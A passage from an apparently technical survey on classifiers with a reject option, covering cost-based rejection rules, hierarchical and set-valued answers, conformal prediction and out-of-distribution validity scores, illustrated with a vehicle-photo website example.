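| Photograph | Confidence | Chance of being invalid | Threshold of 0.7 on confidence | Cost of answering | Cost of rejecting | Cheaper decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sports car or sedan | 0.52 | 0% | Reject | 0.066 | 0.3 | Answer |
| B: sports car or truck | 0.52 | 0% | Reject | 0.462 | 0.3 | Reject |
| C: sports car or toy | 0.97 | 20% | Answer | 1.01 | 0.24 | Reject |

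With a threshold of 0.7, the classifier rejects A and accepts C, the reverse of what the website needs. Moving the threshold does not help. The classifier accepts A only if the threshold is 0.52 or lower, and then it also accepts B and C. It rejects C only if the threshold is above 0.97, and then it rejects nearly everything. A and B have the same confidence, so no rule that uses confidence alone can separate them.

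The classifier already provides all three probabilities, so to handle A and B the designer only has to weight them by cost. Separating C from a real sports car also requires a validity score.

Narasimhan and colleagues prove that a confidence threshold can be arbitrarily bad at deciding which inputs are invalid. In their example, all the known classes are equally likely for every input. With three classes, the confidence is one third whether the input is certainly valid or almost certainly invalid, so any threshold either accepts all inputs or rejects them all.

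They also show that high confidence can be a warning sign. Confidence is the label's overall probability divided by the probability that the input is valid. If a photograph has a 10% chance of showing a sports car, a 90% chance of showing a boat, which isn't on the list, and no chance of showing any other listed vehicle, the confidence in "sports car" is 0.1/0.1 = 1. If mistakes between classes are ignored, the best rule rejects an input when its confidence is more than a certain multiple of the label's overall probability, about 1.06 with the website's costs. But a classifier trained only on valid inputs doesn't provide that overall probability.

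### Fixing a limit instead of a cost

Some designers cannot put errors and rejections on one scale. A hospital, for example, would have to express a missed tumour and ten minutes of a radiologist's time in the same unit. Such designers can replace the rejection cost with a limit in one of two ways.

A *bounded-error* design sets a maximum average cost for the labels that the classifier returns and maximizes coverage within that limit. If every error costs 1, this average is the error rate. A *bounded-coverage* design sets a minimum coverage and minimizes the average cost. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc and colleagues call the first kind "bounded-improvement" and prove that both lead to the same form of rule as explicit costs. The classifier picks the label with the lowest expected cost and rejects when r(x) is above a threshold determined by the chosen limit.

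Suppose the website receives 1,000 valid photographs. For 800 of them r(x) is 0.01, for 100 it is 0.1, and for the remaining 100 it is 0.46, as for photograph B. The manager requires an average cost of at most 0.05 per published label. The classifier accepts the photographs with the lowest r(x) first. The first 900 have an average cost of 0.02, so it can also accept 65 of the difficult ones without the average exceeding 0.05. Because those 100 all have the same r(x), the classifier would have to pick the 65 at random. Such ties are rare with real photographs, so a plain threshold on r(x) is enough.

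The result meets the manager's limit but wastes money if a rejection costs 0.3. Publishing labels for the 65 photographs costs 0.46 each, which brings the total, including rejections, to 58.4. The total would have been 48 if the classifier had rejected all 100. An average limit lets easy inputs offset difficult ones that the classifier should have rejected, so a designer who uses one should check the threshold it produces. Here the threshold is 0.46, which implies that a rejection costs 0.46, and the manager can judge whether that is realistic.

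*Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* describes a design with a minimum coverage and a separate limit on the share of invalid inputs that the classifier may accept. Within these limits, the designer minimizes the average cost on valid inputs. The best rule is again a threshold on r(x) plus a multiple of g(x), but now the designer has to search for both the multiple and the threshold.

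Franc and colleagues tested this on artificial data, where they knew all the densities. Each input was a single number, and there were three classes. A quarter of the inputs were invalid and lay in the middle of the third class. The test required coverage of at least 70% and acceptance of at most 20% of the invalid inputs. No threshold on r(x) alone could meet both limits. A threshold on g(x) alone met them with an error rate of 15.7% on the accepted valid inputs, and the best combination of the two scores lowered this to 13.3%. The improvement is modest, and in real use the densities are unknown, but the example shows that a pair of limits can be impossible to meet with the wrong score.

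Unlike costs, limits of this kind let the designer set the rule without knowing π, because coverage and the share of invalid inputs accepted do not depend on π. In *SCOD*, Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) consider this important because π is unknown and often changes over time.

The advantage disappears if the limit applies to all inputs together. Narasimhan and colleagues limit the total share of rejections, which makes sense when employees have to review every rejected input. Suppose the limit is 50 rejections per 1,000 photographs. If 20 photographs are invalid, the classifier can in principle reject them all and still reject 30 ambiguous vehicles, but if 200 are invalid, it has to accept at least 150 of them. A limit on the share of accepted photographs that are invalid also depends on π. If coverage is 95% and the classifier accepts 10% of invalid inputs, that share is about 0.2% when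 2% of all inputs are invalid and about 2.6% when 20% are.

Fixed limits work better than costs when a contract or regulator has already set them, when the number of reviewers is fixed, or when the share of invalid inputs varies too much to estimate. Costs work better when the designer can trade one error for another, as on the website.

Mixed designs still need a judgement about costs. *SCOD* fixes a minimum coverage but uses a weight α, between 0 and 1, to balance errors on valid inputs against the share of invalid inputs accepted. The main experiments set α to one half, which at 90% coverage multiplies g(x) by 0.9. Under the website's costs, the multiplier is only 5 × 0.02/0.98, or 0.10, because few of its photographs are invalid. Equal weighting would therefore make the website's classifier reject far too many genuine vehicles that slightly resemble invalid inputs.

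### What the derivation assumes

The rule gives the lowest possible expected cost only if the numbers it uses are correct. The first problem is that a network's class probabilities may be badly calibrated. Suppose the classifier gives a photograph 0.8 for sports car and 0.2 for truck, so r(x) is 0.2 and it answers. If 35% of such photographs in fact show trucks, the true expected cost of answering is 0.35, and it should have rejected the photograph. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes several thresholds related to the classes. That can help if, for instance, the classifier is more overconfident about cars than about trucks.

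The ratio g(x) is harder to obtain, because the designer rarely has a representative sample of the invalid inputs that will arrive. In *SCOD*, Franc and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from valid examples can guarantee a nearly optimal rule for every possible kind of invalid input. Suppose two websites have identical training photographs of vehicles, but users of one upload sofas by mistake and users of the other upload toy cars. Any method that uses only the training photographs treats both sites alike, even though the best rule for each is different. Such a method may still work well on a particular site, but every method for estimating g(x) relies on either an assumption about what invalid inputs look like or examples of them.

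The density of valid inputs, v(x), has a similar gap. A designer who estimates it from the training set alone will get a ratio that is too high for valid but unfamiliar photographs, such as the sedan under snow.

The derivation also assumes that the total cost is the sum of separate costs for each input, which lets the designer decide about each photograph on its own. This assumption fails if the tenth bogus advertisement in a day does more harm than the first, or if each rejection lengthens a queue. The derivation also assumes that a false acceptance has the same cost whatever the label. If labelling a toy "truck" did less harm than labelling it "sports car", the classifier would have to account for that difference when choosing the label. Finally, the derivation treats π and u(x) as fixed, but people who want to deceive the classifier will look for inputs that it accepts.

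Uncertainty about these numbers matters only where it could change a decision. The decisions on A and B stay the same for any rejection cost between 0.066 and 0.462. The limit for C would be 8.8% if a false acceptance cost 3 and 2.8% if it cost 10, so the site should reject a photograph with a 20% chance of being invalid either way. If g stays at 12.25 and the share of invalid inputs varies between 1% and 4%, that chance ranges from 11% to 34%, which is still too high to label the photograph at a false-acceptance cost of 5. However, the site should publish a photograph with a 5% chance of being invalid if a false acceptance costs 3 and reject it if one costs 10, so better cost estimates would be most useful for photographs like this one.

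## Giving a coarser answer when similar classes are hard to tell apart

So far the website's classifier has had to choose one of its three classes or reject the photograph. It gives photograph A probabilities of 0.52 for sports car, 0.46 for sedan and 0.02 for truck, so it publishes the label "sports car", which has almost a 50% chance of being wrong, even though the probability that the photograph shows a car is 0.98. The site could instead list the vehicle under the coarser label "car", or use the set {sports car, sedan} and ask the seller to choose.

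Guessing within the group is the simplest option, since every later step already accepts the three class names. A coarse label is wrong less often, but it is useful only if the application can act on it. For example, an insurer with no price for "car" can't use that label. A set can combine classes from different groups, such as sports car and truck, but a person or another program then has to choose between them. Rejection makes sense if a better photograph would show which class is correct and sellers don't mind taking one.

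### What a coarse label costs

Suppose that listing a car as just "car" incurs a loss of 0.02, because a few buyers who filter by body type miss it, and that listing a truck as "car" still incurs a loss of 1. For photograph A, the label "car" has an expected loss of 0.98 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.040, compared with 0.066 for "sports car".

Photograph B has probabilities of 0.52 for sports car, 0.02 for sedan and 0.46 for truck, so answering "car" has an expected loss of 0.54 × 0.02 + 0.46 × 1 = 0.471. This is slightly worse than answering "sports car" and much worse than rejecting. Even with no penalty for a correct coarse label, the expected loss would be 0.46, because the uncertainty is about whether the vehicle is a car at all.

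A set of labels could help with B. Suppose the site shows the seller the two most probable labels, answering incurs a loss of 0.1, and a seller who answers "neither" has to send another photograph. The expected loss is then 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.106 for either photograph.

| Answer | Cost for A | Cost for B |
|---|---|---|
| "Sports car" | 0.066 | 0.462 |
| "Car" | 0.040 | 0.471 |
| Ask the seller to choose between two labels | 0.106 | 0.106 |
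| Reject | 0.300 | 0.300 |

If the site can't ask such a question, rejecting remains the cheapest option for B.

Whether "car" is a better label than "sports car" for photograph A depends on the penalty for a correct but coarse label. If that penalty is c, the two labels have the same expected penalty when 0.98 × c + 0.02 = 0.066, or c ≈ 0.047. The probability of a truck adds the same amount to both sides, so only the split between the two kinds of car matters. If c is 0.02, the site should use "car" when the less likely kind holds more than 20% of the probability of a car, and name the likelier kind otherwise. If c is 0.05 or more, it should never use "car", because when the photograph shows a car, naming the likelier kind has an expected penalty of at most 0.05.

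### Moving up a hierarchy

With more than two levels, the classifier also has to decide how far to generalise. Davis (2022), in *Confident AI*, illustrates a bottom-up procedure with a hypothetical vehicle classifier that must reach 90% confidence:

1. The most probable class is "Toyota sedan", at 61%. This is too low, so the classifier moves to the next label up.
2. "Sedan" also includes Hondas and other makes. Adding their probabilities gives 84%, which is still too low.
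3. "Car" adds coupes, hatchbacks and other body styles. The total is 98%, so the classifier returns "car".

Confidence never falls as the classifier moves to coarser labels, because each step adds classes and removes none. Every label above a correct one is also correct, and a coarser label may still be correct when the first is wrong. For example, if the classifier labels a Honda sedan as a Toyota, the coarser label "sedan" is still correct.

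The sums are reliable only if all the probabilities are calibrated, including the small ones, which Davis warns is hard to achieve. One of his earlier methods therefore uses labelled examples to estimate how likely each coarse label is to be right given its sum.

With a 90% requirement, this procedure returns "car" for photograph A. For B, the probability rises only from 0.52 to 0.54 at the first step up, so the procedure continues to the root of the hierarchy, the label that covers everything, which here amounts to a rejection. Both decisions also minimize expected cost. But if a photograph gets 0.85 for sports car, 0.13 for sedan and 0.02 for truck, the procedure still returns "car", although "sports car" has a lower expected cost (0.033 against 0.040), because a fixed confidence requirement ignores how much less useful the answer becomes with each step up.

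### Hierarchical selective classification

In *Hierarchical Selective Classification*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2024) tested this kind of procedure, which they call Climbing, on 1,115 networks trained on ImageNet. They divide each network's scores by a constant to improve calibration, then add up probabilities as Davis does.

They compare labels at different levels by how much information each one keeps. A label that covers n of N classes scores 1 − log(n)/log(N). With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a single class scores 1, a label covering ten classes scores 0.67, one covering 100 scores 0.33, and the root, which covers them all, scores 0. One of their networks was wrong on 13% of images when it always named a single class. With a confidence threshold of 0.77, its error rate fell to 4% and its average score to 0.8.

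Across all thresholds, Climbing improved the trade-off between errors and information by almost 15% on average, compared with rejecting every image whose single-class confidence was too low. On six networks trained to recognise species, the improvement was 24%. Another rule, which picks the most specific label above the threshold from anywhere in the hierarchy, gained only 7% on ImageNet. Raising the threshold can also change that rule's answer from a correct label to a wrong one, which can't happen with Climbing.

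The information score is based on the number of classes and doesn't account for how people use them. Few buyers on the website would mind the answer "car", yet it would score only 0.37, which implies that most of the useful information is lost. A designer who knows how much harm each possible answer would do should use that instead of the score.

A designer who has an accuracy target but no set penalties can use a calibration set to choose the threshold. For each labelled image in the set, Goren and colleagues find the lowest threshold at which Climbing ends on a correct label. An image whose most probable class is right needs no threshold, while a Honda sedan in Davis's example needs one just above 0.61. They then sort these values and, with 999 images and a target of 95%, take the 950th lowest, because about 95% of new images should need no more than that.

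This works if the new images come from the same source as the calibration images. The accuracy still depends somewhat on which images are in the calibration set. With 5,000 calibration images and a 95% target, the accuracy will be within about half a percentage point of the target nine times out of ten. The target applies to all wrong labels together, so it doesn't limit how many of the remaining 5% are cars listed as trucks.

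The idea of giving up detail to reach a chosen accuracy goes back to Deng, Krause and colleagues' *Hedging Your Bets* (2012). Their algorithm, DARTS, balances the information each label provides against accuracy, aiming for the most specific answers that still meet the target. When Goren and colleagues compared DARTS with their own method at a target of 95%, DARTS missed the target by 0.69 percentage points on average and their method by 0.02, with similar information scores. At 99%, their method kept nearly twice as much information (0.40 against 0.22). At 70%, both missed by more than ten points, presumably because most of the networks were already more accurate than that without coarse labels.

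### Returning a set of labels

A hierarchy limits the answers to groups defined in advance. *On Reject and Refine Options in Multicategory Classification* (Zhang, Wang and Qiao, 2017) instead lets the classifier return any set of classes it cannot rule out. The method computes a margin for each class, without estimating probabilities. If a class has a clearly positive margin, the classifier returns it. If none does, but some margins are clearly negative, it rules those classes out and returns the rest as a set. If all the margins are close to zero, it rejects the input.

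In one simulation, four equally common classes each fill a square in a different corner of a plane. The squares overlap, so points near the borders could belong to two classes and points in the centre to any of the four. Zhang and colleagues added 98 measurements of noise to the two coordinates, trained on 150 points, tuned on another 150 and tested on 12,000. They repeated this 100 times.

The classifier gave a single label to 49% of the test points, gave a set of classes to 29%, and rejected 22%. Most sets had two classes. On the points that received a set, a version that could only name one class or reject was wrong 45.35% of the time, whereas 1.581% of the sets left out the true class.

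Much of this fall comes from how the comparison was set up. Where two classes overlap evenly, any single guess is wrong half the time, and naming both is almost always right. The study also gave no penalty to a set that contained the true class. If resolving a correct set carried more than about 0.44 times the penalty for an error, guessing would have had a lower total penalty on these points. The result still shows that the classifier found the ambiguous points and correctly ruled out the other classes, despite the noise and the small training set.

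Sets also reduced errors on real data. A classifier that used gene activity to identify four subtypes of a brain tumour gave sets to 19% of patients. The error rate for these patients fell from 39.53% with single labels to 3.724% with sets. Over three quarters of the two-member sets were either Classical with Mesenchymal or Neural with Proneural. With the handwritten digits 3, 4 and 9, the most common pair was 4 and 9. A designer can use such pairs to find which classes look alike.

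### What conformal sets guarantee

*Conformal prediction* is a way of choosing sets so that they contain the true class at a rate fixed in advance. den Hengst, Blin and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Conformal Classification*, describe the standard version. For the website, with a target of 90%, it could work like this:

1. Take 999 labelled vehicle photographs that played no part in training.
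2. For each, record 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true class, so that a high value means a bad miss.
3. Sort the values and take the 900th lowest. Suppose it is 0.7.
4. For a new photograph, return every class whose value is at most 0.7, which means every class with a probability of at least 0.3.

Photograph A then gets {sports car, sedan} and B gets {sports car, truck}. A photograph with 0.97 for sports car gets that label alone.

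A new photograph's set is guaranteed to contain the true class with at least 90% probability. This guarantee holds for any classifier, though a poor one needs larger sets. As with the Climbing threshold, new photographs have to come from the same source as the calibration set.

The 90% is an average over all images. Of 1,000 photographs, the sets could be right for 850 of the 900 taken in daylight but only 50 of the 100 taken in snow. Some sets can even be empty, so an individual set doesn't necessarily have a 90% chance of being right. In *Conformal Prediction in Hierarchical Classification with Constrained Representation Complexity* (Mortier, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2025), one method returned an average of 0.92 classes per image on a collection where the classifier was already right 90% of the time. Some of those sets were therefore empty, but that didn't mean the images were invalid,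 since every test image belonged to a known class.

### Conformal sets that follow a hierarchy

A guaranteed set may be a long list, and recent work tries to shorten it with coarse labels. Mortier and colleagues compared unrestricted sets with answers made of one label from a hierarchy, or at most three. All three kinds contained the true class about 90% of the time, but the average number of classes they covered differed greatly:

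| Image collection | Number of classes | Unrestricted set | One label | Up to three labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 10 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 256 | 3.6 | 44.7 | 20.3 |
| PlantCLEF 2015 (wild plants) | 1,000 | 44.1 | 520.9 | 389.7 |

The plants did so badly because species that look alike often belong to distant branches of the botanical hierarchy. For a photograph of *Lotus corniculatus*, the only single label that met the requirement was the root, which covers all 1,000 species. Allowing three labels narrowed the answer to three similar-looking species, including the right one. Photograph B has the same problem on a smaller scale. A coarse label helps only if the hierarchy groups together the classes that the classifier confuses.

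den Hengst and colleagues let the answer mix single classes and coarse labels, and choose the mixture by counting the labels and adding a small penalty for each class they cover. On ImageNet, with a target of 98%, ordinary conformal sets contained 11 classes on average. The mixed answers had fewer than four labels but covered 86 classes. Replacing each ordinary set with the lowest single label that covered it gave answers spanning 345 classes. Whether four labels covering 86 classes are more useful than a list of 11 depends on the user. In a small study, people preferred the mixed answers for images 71% of the time, but those people were the method's own developers, and they could tell which answer was which.

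The experiments also show that the guarantee no longer holds if the software computes several valid sets for an image and keeps the most convenient one, because a set may be short only because it leaves out the true class. Without a correction, the ImageNet answers contained the true class only 93% of the time instead of 98%.

*Reliable Hierarchical Operating System Fingerprinting via Conformal Prediction* (2026) applies conformal sets to identifying a computer's operating system from its network traffic. It describes two schemes, one that calibrates a separate set at each level of the hierarchy and one that calibrates only the most specific level and derives the coarser sets from it. Sets calibrated separately can contradict each other. For example, if the coarse level required a probability of 0.5 and the fine level 0.3, photograph B would get {car} at the coarse level and {sports car,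 truck} at the fine level. Deriving the coarse set from the fine one gives {car, truck}, which is consistent with the fine set but less specific than {car}.

### Training for milder mistakes

Another approach is to train the network so that its mistakes fall on similar classes. *Making Better Mistakes* (Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) measured the severity of a mistake by how far up the WordNet hierarchy one must go to find a label covering both the right and the wrong class. Over several years, networks made far fewer mistakes on ImageNet, but the severity of the remaining mistakes hardly changed.

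They proposed two changes to training. The first splits the usual penalty, −log p for the right class, into one part for each level of the hierarchy and gives the finer levels less weight. Suppose photographs A and B both show sports cars, and the classifier gives "sports car" a probability of 0.52 for each. The usual penalty is then 0.654 for both. For A, 0.020 of it comes from doubt about whether the vehicle is a car and 0.634 from doubt about which kind of car it is. For B, the parts are 0.616 and 0.038. Halving the weight of the second part gives 0.337 for A and 0.635 for B, so training focuses more on separating cars from trucks.

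The second change replaces the single right answer with *soft labels*, which give similar classes a share of the target. At one setting that later researchers tested, the target for a photo of a sports car would be 0.87 sports car, 0.12 sedan and 0.02 truck (rounded). Unlike the penalty that Sengupta and colleagues tried, soft labels still favour the right kind of car.

Later, *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues, 2021) found that at settings where these methods seemed to reduce severity most, they had largely just added mild mistakes. The usual measure averages severity over the mistakes alone, so extra mild ones lower it. Suppose a vehicle classifier makes 20 cross-group errors of severity 2 and 30 within-group confusions of severity 1, for an average of 1.4. If retraining adds 50 within-group confusions and prevents none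 of the cross-group errors, the average falls to 1.2, while the website's costs rise by 5.

*Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (2022) reports the same weakness in the measure. On one large image collection, several methods, including both from Bertinetto and colleagues, had a lower average severity than the paper's own method but made many more mistakes at every level.

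Karthik and colleagues also found that hierarchy-aware networks were badly calibrated. This is unsurprising with soft labels, since the target is 0.87 even when the photograph is perfectly clear. Poor calibration is a serious drawback for coarse labels and cost-based rejection.

They recommend ordinary training followed by the rule from the previous section, which picks the label with the lowest expected cost. It needs no retraining and lost very little accuracy in their tests. However, they prove that if costs follow the levels of a hierarchy, this rule never changes the first choice when one class has a probability above 0.5. Modern networks often assign a probability that high, so the rule mostly improved the order of the runners-up, which matters for an application that shows a list of suggestions. The website's costs do follow a hierarchy, but they still affect whether it should publish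 the first choice, give the coarser answer "car", or reject the input.

### Why a coarse label does not catch a sofa

All these methods divide the probability among the known classes, even when the input belongs to none of them. The sofa from the first section received 0.705 for sports car and 0.259 for sedan. If the site required 90% confidence in a single class, it would reject the sofa. If it allowed coarse labels, the classifier would move up one level to "car", where the total is 0.964, and the site would publish the sofa under that label. Adding coarse labels can therefore increase false acceptances. Conformal sets have the same weakness. With the cut-off of 0.3 used above, the sofa gets the label "sports car" alone, and the guarantee doesn't apply because no set of vehicle classes could contain the right answer.

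The root of the hierarchy can help reject invalid inputs if it means "unknown" instead of "some kind of vehicle". In Davis's procedure, a badly corrupted input may reach the root and be labeled "UNKNOWN". An image of noise that gets one third for each class would do this, since "car" reaches only 0.67. But photograph B, a real vehicle, also reaches the root, and the sofa doesn't. The root collects inputs that the classifier can't place in any one group, but the classifier does place many invalid inputs in a group.

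Some inputs are invalid only at the finest level. An estate car is neither a sports car nor a sedan, but "car" is a good answer for it. Bertinetto and colleagues mention Redmon and Farhadi's earlier suggestion that hierarchical classifiers might handle unknown kinds of object better for this reason. If the website accepts "car" as a final label, then when measuring false acceptances it should count estate cars as valid at that level and sofas as invalid at every level.

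## Recognising invalid inputs and combining that with the classifier's confidence

The rule for answering or rejecting uses r(x), the lowest expected loss of any label, and g(x), which is high for photographs that are more common among invalid inputs than among valid ones. Designers can rarely calculate g(x), so they use a validity score instead. Confidence takes the least extra computation of the possible scores because the classifier already computes it.

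### High confidence in meaningless images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) showed that a classifier's confidence can be a very poor test of whether an input is valid. They used an evolutionary program that repeatedly changed images at random and kept those that a network labelled with the highest confidence. Their digit-recognition network misread only 0.94% of ordinary handwritten digits. But in fewer than 50 generations, every run produced images of static that the network labelled as digits with at least 99.99% confidence.

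A network trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations of changes to single pixels, the median confidence was only 21.59%, although images for 45 classes reached 99%. When the program built its images from regular patterns instead, the median rose to 88.11% after 5,000 generations. Many of these images contained a feature that distinguishes the class. The "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. The network could tell starfish from the other 999 classes without learning what a whole starfish looks like.

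The images received the lowest confidence for the many breeds of cat and dog. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that an image resembling one breed also scores well for related breeds, so softmax divides the probability among them. If that is right, using a coarse label such as "dog" would add the breeds' probabilities back together and remove this protection against confidently accepting invalid images.

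These images came from a deliberate search, so they don't show how often an ordinary invalid input gets high confidence. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that no search is needed if inputs can be arbitrarily large. A ReLU is a unit that outputs zero for a negative number and leaves a positive one unchanged, and networks built from such units are very common. The argument has three steps:

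1. The network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every class score is a linear function of the input.
2. If one multiplies an input by a growing factor α, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there, the gaps between the class scores grow roughly in proportion to α.
3. Softmax turns a growing gap into a probability that approaches one.

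For example, if the three scores are 0.2α, 0.1α and 0, the confidence is 0.665 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 100. The proof covers almost every direction away from the data, and rescaling the scores does not help.

Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs, because pixels have a maximum brightness. It matters more for measurements without a natural limit, such as a sensor reading in the wrong units. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a specially constructed extra class outweighs the original classes far from the training data, which prevents high confidence in them there. But this guarantee doesn't cover a photograph of a sofa, because its pixel values are ordinary.

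Confidence remains a weak validity score for ordinary photographs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, including much newer designs than Nguyen's. With each threshold set to give 95% coverage, confidence and similar scores accepted, on average, more than 60% of the out-of-distribution images.

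### Four validity scores

The first is confidence, the top softmax probability:

score = max(p_1, p_2, p_3)

*Energy* uses the class scores before softmax:

score = log[exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + exp(s_3)]

The sports car, with scores of 3, 2 and 0, and the sofa, with scores of −5, −6 and −8, both have a softmax confidence of 0.705. Their energies differ, at 3.35 for the sports car and −4.65 for the sofa, because energy keeps the overall level of the scores, which softmax cancels.

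Energy also suits an application that tolerates confusing similar classes. If the classifier scores a photograph 3 for sports car, 3 for sedan and 0 for truck, its confidence is only 0.49, but its energy is 3.72, higher than that of the clearer sports car. Doubt between the two kinds of car therefore doesn't lower the energy. However, ordinary training doesn't force invalid inputs to have low scores. In the example with the growing factor α, energy rises from 2.4 to 20 as the input moves further from the data.

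Newer variants combine the class scores differently. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues, 2025) adds several of the next-highest class scores to the highest one, and reports a false-acceptance rate on ImageNet 6.73% lower than with the highest score alone. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) measures the gap between the highest class score and the rest, and reports a false-acceptance rate 2.26% lower than with confidence. This gap is a poor choice for the website because it shrinks when sports car and sedan get similar scores, and it is the same for the sofa as for the sports car in the example above.

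A third kind of score measures *distance to the training features*. Just before it computes the class scores, a network describes the image by a list of numbers called features. Let z be the features of a new image, μ_c the average features of class c, and Σ a table of how the features vary and move together within classes. The Mahalanobis score is:

score = −min over c of (z − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)ᵀ

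If the features vary independently, this means dividing each difference by that feature's usual spread, squaring the results and adding them up. For example, if two features have spreads of 2 and 0.5, and a photograph differs from the nearest class average by 2 on each, the sum is (2/2)² + (2/0.5)² = 17. The second feature contributes 16 of the 17 because valid photographs vary less on it.

A distance score can only detect differences that the network's features capture. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, because its training had never required it to distinguish the two. The Mahalanobis score ranked a random valid image above a random dog image only 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

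The fourth score comes from a *generative model*, which learns how the valid images themselves are distributed instead of how to separate their classes:

score = log p(x)

Here p(x) is the density that the model assigns to the image. Li and colleagues recount several studies in which such models assigned higher densities to odd inputs than to valid ones, so p(x) can be unreliable as a test of validity, even though it looks like the most direct one.

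This can happen even when the model is exact. Suppose valid images consist of 1,000 pixels, each independently white with probability 0.6 and otherwise black. A typical image has about 600 white pixels and 400 black ones, but the single most probable image is entirely white. It is about 10⁷⁰ times as probable as any particular typical image, because changing each of the 400 black pixels to white multiplies the probability by 1.5. An all-white image still almost never occurs, because there are vastly more typical images.

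Density also leaves out where invalid inputs fall, which g(x) depends on. In an example from Li and colleagues, each input is a single number. Valid numbers are spread around 0 and invalid ones around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. An exact model of the valid numbers gives 1 a density about 4.5 times that of −2. But g is about 400 times higher at 1 than at −2, so 1 is more likely to be invalid. In their experiments, better generative models did not reliably detect more invalid images, and a modern diffusion model could fail completely.

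### Invalid inputs close to the known classes

Researchers call invalid inputs *near-OOD* if they resemble the known classes, as a delivery van does for the website, and *far-OOD* if they are clearly different, like a sofa. In *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) trained a common type of network on 200 ImageNet classes and tested it on invalid images from nine sources. Besides confidence and energy, they tested ViM, which combines energy with a *residual*, the part of an image's features that lies outside the main directions in which valid images vary.

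The table gives the percentage of each kind of image that got through when the threshold accepted 95% of the correctly classified valid images:

| Score | Valid images with a wrong label | Similar classes (near) | Textures (far) | Random noise (far) | Average of invalid sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 52.1 | 59.7 | 36.6 | 56.8 | 43.3 |
| Energy | 69.8 | 68.7 | 22.5 | 29.1 | 35.3 |
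| ViM | 78.1 | 80.3 | 7.6 | 0.3 | 38.1 |

ViM rejects almost all of the noise but accepts four fifths of the images from similar classes, far more than confidence does. The average does not show this difference, so a designer should compare scores on the kinds of invalid input that the application receives.

Franc and colleagues report a similar pattern in *SCOD* with a newer score, ASH, which sets many of the features to zero before computing the class scores. They used images from OpenOOD, a standard collection of tests, and a network trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They averaged the error rate on accepted valid images and the false-acceptance rate, then averaged the result over all levels of coverage. On three far sources, this figure was 10.9% with confidence and 7.6% with ASH. On two near sources, it was 15.5% with confidence and 16.4% with ASH.

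Larger networks trained on more varied images detect invalid inputs better, but progress on near-OOD inputs is slow. Li and colleagues took the features of a very large network trained on images from across the internet, and trained a separate classifier on them to distinguish valid images from near-OOD ones. Even with labelled examples of both, this classifier ranked a valid image above an invalid one less than 95% of the time. No score computed from those features can be expected to do much better.

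### Do these scores answer the right question?

Li and colleagues argue that small improvements to such scores do not address the underlying problem. Confidence measures how strongly the classifier favours one known class over the others, and feature distance measures how unusual the features are. A designer wants to know whether the image belongs to any known class, and training a classifier only to separate known classes does not require it to learn that.

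Their evidence includes errors in both directions. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so the classifier is rightly unsure which label to give. Confidence and related scores could barely distinguish these valid photographs from invalid ones, ranking them correctly only about 60% of the time. The networks were also as confident about photographs of striped textures, which belonged to no known class, as they were about valid images.

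Combining features and class scores did not consistently help, and neither did measuring how much several plausible versions of a network disagree. When Li and colleagues trained a small classifier on more valid data, its plausible versions became more alike, and it detected invalid images less well. More car photographs would have the same effect, because they would make the versions agree about cars without providing any information about sofas.

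Some of the evidence is weaker for a designer who cares about whether inputs are valid rather than whether they are OOD. In one test, a classifier that decides whether one sentence follows from another accepted over 95% of sentence pairs from a different collection, SNLI. Li and colleagues count this as a failure, but SNLI has the same task and the same three answers, so its pairs are valid inputs that most applications would want to accept. It is more worrying that the classifier also accepted more than 92% of pairs from a third collection, QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question.

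Xia and Bouganis had already partly defended the use of confidence. They argued that if a system should reject both invalid inputs and valid inputs that it would mislabel, it doesn't need to tell them apart. This argument is good when every wrong label is harmful. It fails for the website, which should label photograph A even though the classifier has low confidence because it can't decide between sports car and sedan. The critique is therefore most serious for applications that tolerate confusion between similar classes.

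A score can be useful even if it doesn't measure validity itself. ViM rejected 99.7% of the random noise, which might be enough for an application whose only invalid inputs come from a broken camera. The disagreement is largely about whether designers know in advance what kinds of invalid input to expect. Li and colleagues consider such knowledge unrealistic in many cases, such as autonomous driving, but it is more plausible for a website that keeps its users' uploads.

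### Training with examples of invalid inputs

If a designer has examples of invalid inputs, the most direct approach is to add a "none of these" class and train the classifier to assign those examples to it. Softmax then divides the probability among four classes. If the new class scores −1 for the sofa and the vehicle scores remain −5, −6 and −8, "none of these" gets a probability of 0.97.

The probability a classifier gives to "none of these" depends on the share of invalid examples in training. Suppose half the training photographs were invalid and the classifier gives photograph C, the possible toy car, a probability of 0.925 for "none of these". The odds are 0.925 to 0.075, or about 12.3 to 1. On the website only 2% of photographs are invalid, so the designer has to multiply these odds by 0.02/0.98. That gives odds of about 0.25 to 1, or a 20% chance that photograph C is invalid.

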